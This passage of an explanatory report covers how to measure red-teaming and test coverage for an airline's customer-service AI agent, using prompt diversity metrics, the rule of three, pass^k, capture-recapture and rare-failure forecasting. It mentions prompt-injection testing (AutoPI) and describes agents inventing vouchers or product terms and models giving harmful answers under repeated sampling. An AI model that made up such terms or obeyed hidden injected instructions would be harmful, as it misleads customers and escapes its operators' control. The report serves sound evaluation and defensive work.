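They conclude that the benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered. That is a fair summary of the averages for the first two models, but the uncovered share was below 20% in 17 of the 36 combinations of environment and model in the main experiment.

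The benchmarks also do not necessarily cover the other 80%, because the new cases are only those that SafeAudit generated, and nobody knows how many unsafe situations exist. Cases that the agent would have handled safely without any rules also lower the uncovered rate, which helps explain why the same benchmarks look more complete with GPT-5.

SafeAudit instructs the generating model to discard patterns that simple rules would easily block, which raises the rate. But it also permanently drops a case after a single safe run, which can lower the rate when an agent behaves safely only some of the time. The percentages are therefore most useful for comparing methods of generating tests. With GPT-4o-mini, SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than a simple request for failure ideas in all 12 environments.

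The percentages don't apply to hallucinations, because an agent can send a file to the wrong person without saying anything false, and it can invent a voucher without calling a tool. But the airline could use the same test of whether two failures are different. Suppose its suite has 50 questions about invented products such as FlexGuard. If adding the instruction "Don't describe products that aren't in the help articles" fixes the agent's answers to all 50, those questions cover only one pattern. The airline could then generate new conversations and look for hallucinations that this instruction doesn't prevent.

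*TAI3* (2025) audited benchmarks with a simpler list, which divides requests into valid, invalid and underspecified. For the airline, an invalid request might be for a refund on a booking that doesn't exist, and an underspecified one might be "cancel my flight" from a customer with two bookings. The agent could make something up in response to either. In Agent-SafetyBench, which Chen and colleagues also used, only three of the tools examined had any tests with invalid requests, and only one had tests with underspecified requests. Another benchmark, ToolEmu, had no invalid requests.

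### Recording what human testers tried

Human testers choose many of their own questions, so organisers can measure coverage only if somebody records what each attempt was about. The log should include the topic, the kind of probe, the language, the tester's background and whether the agent failed. Suppose the airline's five testers make 280 attempts in two days:

| Topic | Refunds staff (2 people) | Customers (2) | Professional tester (1) | Total |
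|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 70 | 45 | 30 | 145 |
| Change fees | 28 | 20 | 10 | 58 |
| Cancellations | 14 | 22 | 16 | 52 |
| Baggage | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Delays | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Seats, special assistance, travel documents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reporting only the total of 280 attempts would hide gaps in coverage. More than half the attempts were about refunds, and three of the eight topics had none. The testers covered 11 of the 24 combinations of topic and background. No expert tried baggage or delays, so a plausible false answer on either topic could easily have gone unnoticed. If all the attempts were in English, the exercise also provides little evidence about what the agent tells customers who write in Portuguese.

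Another 280 attempts on refunds would double the count but change none of this. If the organisers update the table during the exercise, they can ask the refunds staff to spend the second morning on baggage.

Parloa's report to its clients includes the coverage of its scenario grid and notes on the manual session. Deutsch doesn't mention a record of the testers' backgrounds or languages.

### How different are the prompts?

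Even within one topic, testers may keep asking nearly the same question. Researchers have several ways to measure this repetition, mostly developed for tests of security or harmful content.

The simplest measures compare the wording of prompts. Self-BLEU measures how many words or short phrases a prompt shares with the others, so a lower score means more variety. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) uses a version of Self-BLEU on prompts that a language model has rewritten from the viewpoints of different invented people. It also uses embeddings to measure how far each successful prompt is from its nearest neighbour and from its original version.

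Differences in wording can overstate or understate coverage. Forty rewordings of the Lisbon question may share few words but still test the same rule. "Can you refund my €180 fare?" and "Can you refund my €212 fare?" differ by one word but fall on opposite sides of the approval limit. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) similarly warns that prompts whose embeddings are far apart don't necessarily differ in their style of attack or the kind of risk they test.

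Newer work therefore sorts the successful attacks into categories. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests whether hidden instructions can take over an agent, measures coverage as the share of known techniques that succeeded at least once. A tester who breaks many scenarios with one technique has a high success rate but low coverage. Coverage tends to rise with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at an equal sample size, and the airline would need to do the same when comparing two red teams. It also couldn't use coverage to compare a good agent with a bad one, because even the best testers would score zero against a perfectly truthful agent.

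Coverage of this kind doesn't show whether one category dominates. *ASPIRE* (2026) uses two indices that do. The Gini–Simpson index is the probability that two randomly drawn failures belong to different categories:

Gini–Simpson = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of failures in each category. The other index is the entropy formula used earlier for semantic entropy, divided by its highest possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three red teams each find 20 hallucinations, which the airline sorts into five types:

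| Failures found | Types found | Gini–Simpson | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of one type and 1 of each other type | 5 of 5 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 10 of each of two types | 2 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 4 of each type | 5 of 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The third team did best by every measure. The first team ranks below the second on Gini–Simpson because most of its findings were of one type, but above it on entropy, which gives more weight to the four rare types it also found. An airline that mainly wants to discover new kinds of failure should prefer the first team to the second, because it found three types that the second team missed.

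The airline can compare the types of hallucination that each team or method finds to decide whether a second one is worth paying for. *LLM-Based Robustness Testing of Microservice Applications* (2026) compares automated tests of conventional software using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of types that both runs triggered divided by the number that at least one triggered. If the airline's pipeline finds three types of hallucination and its red team finds two, with one in common, the similarity is 1/4. Together they find four types, one more than the pipeline alone. If the similarity were 1, the second method would have added no new types, but it might still have found new examples of the old ones.

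## What does a test that finds no hallucination show?

A test that finds no hallucinations puts an upper limit on how often the agent hallucinates, which is about 0.2% after 1,500 conversations. The airline can learn about failures the tests missed by comparing what two separate searches found, tracking how quickly new failures turn up, or extrapolating from the questions on which the agent came closest to failing. Each method can give badly wrong results if the tests leave out something that real customers do.

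### The rule of three

Suppose the agent hallucinates in a share p of conversations. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Then take the natural logarithm of both sides. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. This gives:

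−np ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above 3/n, a test of n conversations would have less than a 5% chance of finding no hallucination. The airline can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/1,500, or 0.2%. But an agent with a rate of 0.2% would hallucinate in 2,000 of a million conversations. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the airline would need 30,000 conversations with no hallucination.

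A single hallucination among the 1,500 would raise the limit to about 0.32%. The usual margin-of-error formula doesn't work when a test finds no hallucinations, because it gives 0% ± 0 however few conversations the airline tried. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about this problem and discusses intervals that avoid it.

According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no patient in a trial had. The rule also works for subgroups. If only 60 of the airline's 1,500 conversations were about special assistance, the upper limit on the hallucination rate for that topic is 3/60, or 5%.

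### When the true rate can exceed the limit

The rule assumes that the test conversations contain the same mix of questions as real ones. Suppose all 1,500 test conversations contained only ordinary questions, but 3% of customers ask hard ones and the agent hallucinates on 20% of those. Hard questions alone would then cause 6,000 conversations with hallucinations in a million, three times the limit the rule gives.

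The conversations also have to be independent. If the airline ran 30 scenarios 50 times each, and each scenario either always failed or never did, the 1,500 conversations would contain no more information than 30. The limit would then be 3/30, or 10% of scenarios. In practice, the limit would probably be between 0.2% and 10%.

Finally, the judge has to catch every hallucination. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the limit rises from 0.2% to about 0.24% (0.2%/0.85), which hardly matters. A judge that can't recognise one kind of hallucination is a much bigger problem. If it compares replies only with the help articles, a test that finds no hallucination gives no limit for the rate of errors that come from outdated articles. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives similar advice in medicine, which is to ask how thoroughly anyone looked before relying on a count of zero.

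A judge with a specificity of 0.97 would wrongly flag about 45 of 1,500 conversations without hallucinations. If it flagged none, it probably wasn't working, so a "clean" result should mean that people read the flags and rejected them.

The rule also doesn't apply if the developers kept fixing the agent until it passed the same 1,500 conversations. They need new conversations to find out whether the fixes work more widely.

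### Running each test more than once

If the agent invents a free rebooking in 1 of 20 identical conversations, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. The airline would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three.

An overall score can hide variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) tested a coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. The agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, yet its overall quality score stayed within a few points. The overall score varied more in *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), where an agent that diagnoses software failures scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs with a weaker model. With a stronger model, its scores ranged only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

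*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 runs and found that scores from single runs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely next token.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k. It is the chance that an agent passes the same test k times in a row. If the agent passes each run with probability p, independently of the others, then:

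pass^k = pᵏ

| Runs in a row | Chance that an agent with 95% reliability passes them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 81% |
| 8 | 66% |

When Yao and colleagues published the benchmark, the best agents passed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and their pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%.

The 66% applies only if the agent is 95% reliable on every test. An agent that always passes 95 of 100 tests and always fails the other five also averages 95%, but its pass^8 is 95%. The airline would repair the two agents differently, because failures that happen every time are easier to track down than occasional failures on any of the 100 tests. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates variation between runs of one task from variation between tasks. Running the same tasks more times reduces uncertainty only about those tasks.

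Repeating a test many times can also expose failures that a single run almost never shows. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Some of that increase may come from errors by the judge that labels the answers. If the judge wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it will flag at least one of the 10,000 answers to 63% of the requests even if the model never fails.

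### Estimating what two searches missed

The airline can use the overlap between two searches to estimate how many types of failure neither has found. Suppose its automated suite has found 40 types and its red team 25, including 10 that both found. The airline then knows of 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 types.

The suite found 10 of the red team's 25 types, or 40%. If it found the same share of all types, its 40 types are 40% of the total, so there are about 100:

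estimated total = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

About 45 types would still be undiscovered. The biologist C. G. J. Petersen devised this method in 1896 to count migrating fish. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers have since adapted it to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a document.

The estimate is quite uncertain because it depends on only 10 shared types. A more careful formula, derived in *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012), gives (30 + 1) × (15 + 1) / 10, or about 50 undiscovered types. The standard deviation is 24, so 25 or 75 is also plausible.

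Both calculations assume that all types are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. The table shows what can happen otherwise. In every row there are really 100 types, and the searches find 40 and 25 of them:

| How the searches relate | Types in common | Estimated total | Estimated undiscovered | Actually undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 100 | 45 | 45 |
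| Both find mostly the same easy types | 17 | 59 | 11 | 52 |
| They look in different places | 2 | 500 | 437 | 37 |

In the second row, 25 of the 100 types are easy to find. Each search finds 20 of the easy ones but few of the hard ones. The overlap is large, so the airline concludes that it has found almost all the types, when it has missed more than half. The third row could happen if the suite mostly tests broken tools while the red team mostly argues with the agent about refunds. The airline might then spend months looking for hundreds of failures that don't exist.

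A reader can't detect these errors from the numbers alone. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlaps between incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an agent had taken. In one simulation, the logs lost slightly more records of the actions that were already hardest to see. The 95% intervals then contained the true number only 19% of the time, but they were barely wider than usual.

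Errors in matching failures between the two lists can also distort the estimate. If the red team's "invented voucher" and the suite's "unsupported compensation" are the same failure, listing them separately makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. False alarms also raise the estimate. If 5 of the red team's 25 types turn out not to be hallucinations, and none of those 5 was on the suite's list, removing them lowers the estimate from 100 to 40 × 20 / 10 = 80.

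More searchers can help. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates, so the airline could treat each of its five testers as a separate search. Statistical models can then account for some types being easier to find than others. But if no tester breaks the refund tool, adding testers won't reveal failures that occur only when it breaks.

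The estimate also doesn't measure how often customers run into the undiscovered types, and forty-five types that each occur once in a million conversations matter less than one that occurs every day.

### When to stop looking

The airline can also track how many new types of failure its red team finds per hour. Suppose the five testers make 280 attempts over 14 hours:

| Period (3.5 hours each) | New types | New types per hour |
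|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | 12 | 3.4 |
| Day 1, afternoon | 6 | 1.7 |
| Day 2, morning | 4 | 1.1 |
| Day 2, afternoon | 3 | 0.9 |

A stopping rule might end the exercise when the team finds fewer than one new type every two hours. Under that rule, this team should continue. The organisers should choose the threshold beforehand, so that nobody can stop just because the results look good. They should also count only confirmed failures.

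The time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how often new ones are still appearing. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, examined software that tests a program by feeding it millions of altered inputs. Twelve hours into the test, the last new behaviour had appeared 18 minutes earlier. At 24 hours, it had appeared only 31 seconds earlier, although discoveries had become about nine times rarer.

Böhme instead uses the Good–Turing estimate:

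chance that the next test finds a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of tests

Types that have appeared only once suggest that other rare types remain. If 14 of the red team's 25 types came up only once in the 280 attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt finds a new type is 14/280, or 5%. At 20 attempts an hour, the team can expect about one new type in the next hour, close to its recent rate.

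This estimate covers only failures that the same testers could find by continuing in the same way. The rate may fall because few failures remain, or because the testers are tired or have run out of ideas. Before stopping, the airline could bring in a new tester or test a different subject to see whether the rate rises again.

Testers also build on what they already found, which makes progress harder to predict. The testing software that Böhme studied does this too. Ten minutes into the test, it was forecast to exercise 71.7% of the program's statements by the 15-minute mark, but it reached 83.3%. A human tester who discovers that the agent invents terms for any made-up product could similarly find more hallucinations than forecast.

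### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test records whether the agent failed, but not how close it came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that a model fails on each question. Suppose the airline estimates this probability for 1,000 questions by sampling many replies to each, and finds that it is almost zero for most questions but higher for a few. The researchers found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so the airline can extrapolate from its 1,000 questions to a much larger number.

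They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against how rare they are. On a logarithmic scale, the points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend. Here is an invented example for the airline:

| Questions at least this risky | Chance of a hallucination | How the airline knows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | Measured |
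| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | Forecast |

If the airline asked each of the 1,000 questions once, the agent might well answer them all correctly. But the forecast is that 100,000 questions will include one on which it hallucinates more than a third of the time.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 later ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Within that margin, a forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. They didn't test the method on hallucinations, and they drew both sets of requests from the same source.

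Forecasts from more varied prompts have been less accurate. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

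They show that this can happen when a rare kind of question is missing from the test. If 1 in 5,000 customers asks about bereavement fares, a sample of 1,000 questions will probably contain none, but 100,000 customers will ask about 20. The line fitted to the other questions can't predict how the agent will answer the fare questions. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, but they have tried this only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

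Angell and colleagues had better results forecasting the risk of unseen requests, but their task was easier. They rewrote 309 harmful requests 25 times each, then randomly assigned 30% of the versions to the test and 70% to the set they wanted to predict. Versions of the same request could therefore appear in both sets, and the second set was only about twice as large as the first.

The wording of a request also made a large difference. For one request, the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of the 25 rewrites. If hallucinations are as sensitive to wording, testing one wording thousands of times could badly underestimate the risk.

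Estimating such small probabilities by brute force takes a huge number of samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number by altering the model's internal activity to make failures more common, then correcting the estimate for the alteration. Suppose the altered refund agent invents a voucher in half of its replies, and the original agent is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those replies. The original agent's rate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. It also worked for hallucinations on a set of 20 leading questions, but its advantage was smaller because hallucinations were fairly common there.

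Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and draw more samples from partly written replies that seem likely to end in failure. Both methods need access to the model's internal activity, so an airline that rents a closed model would still have to sample its replies by brute force.
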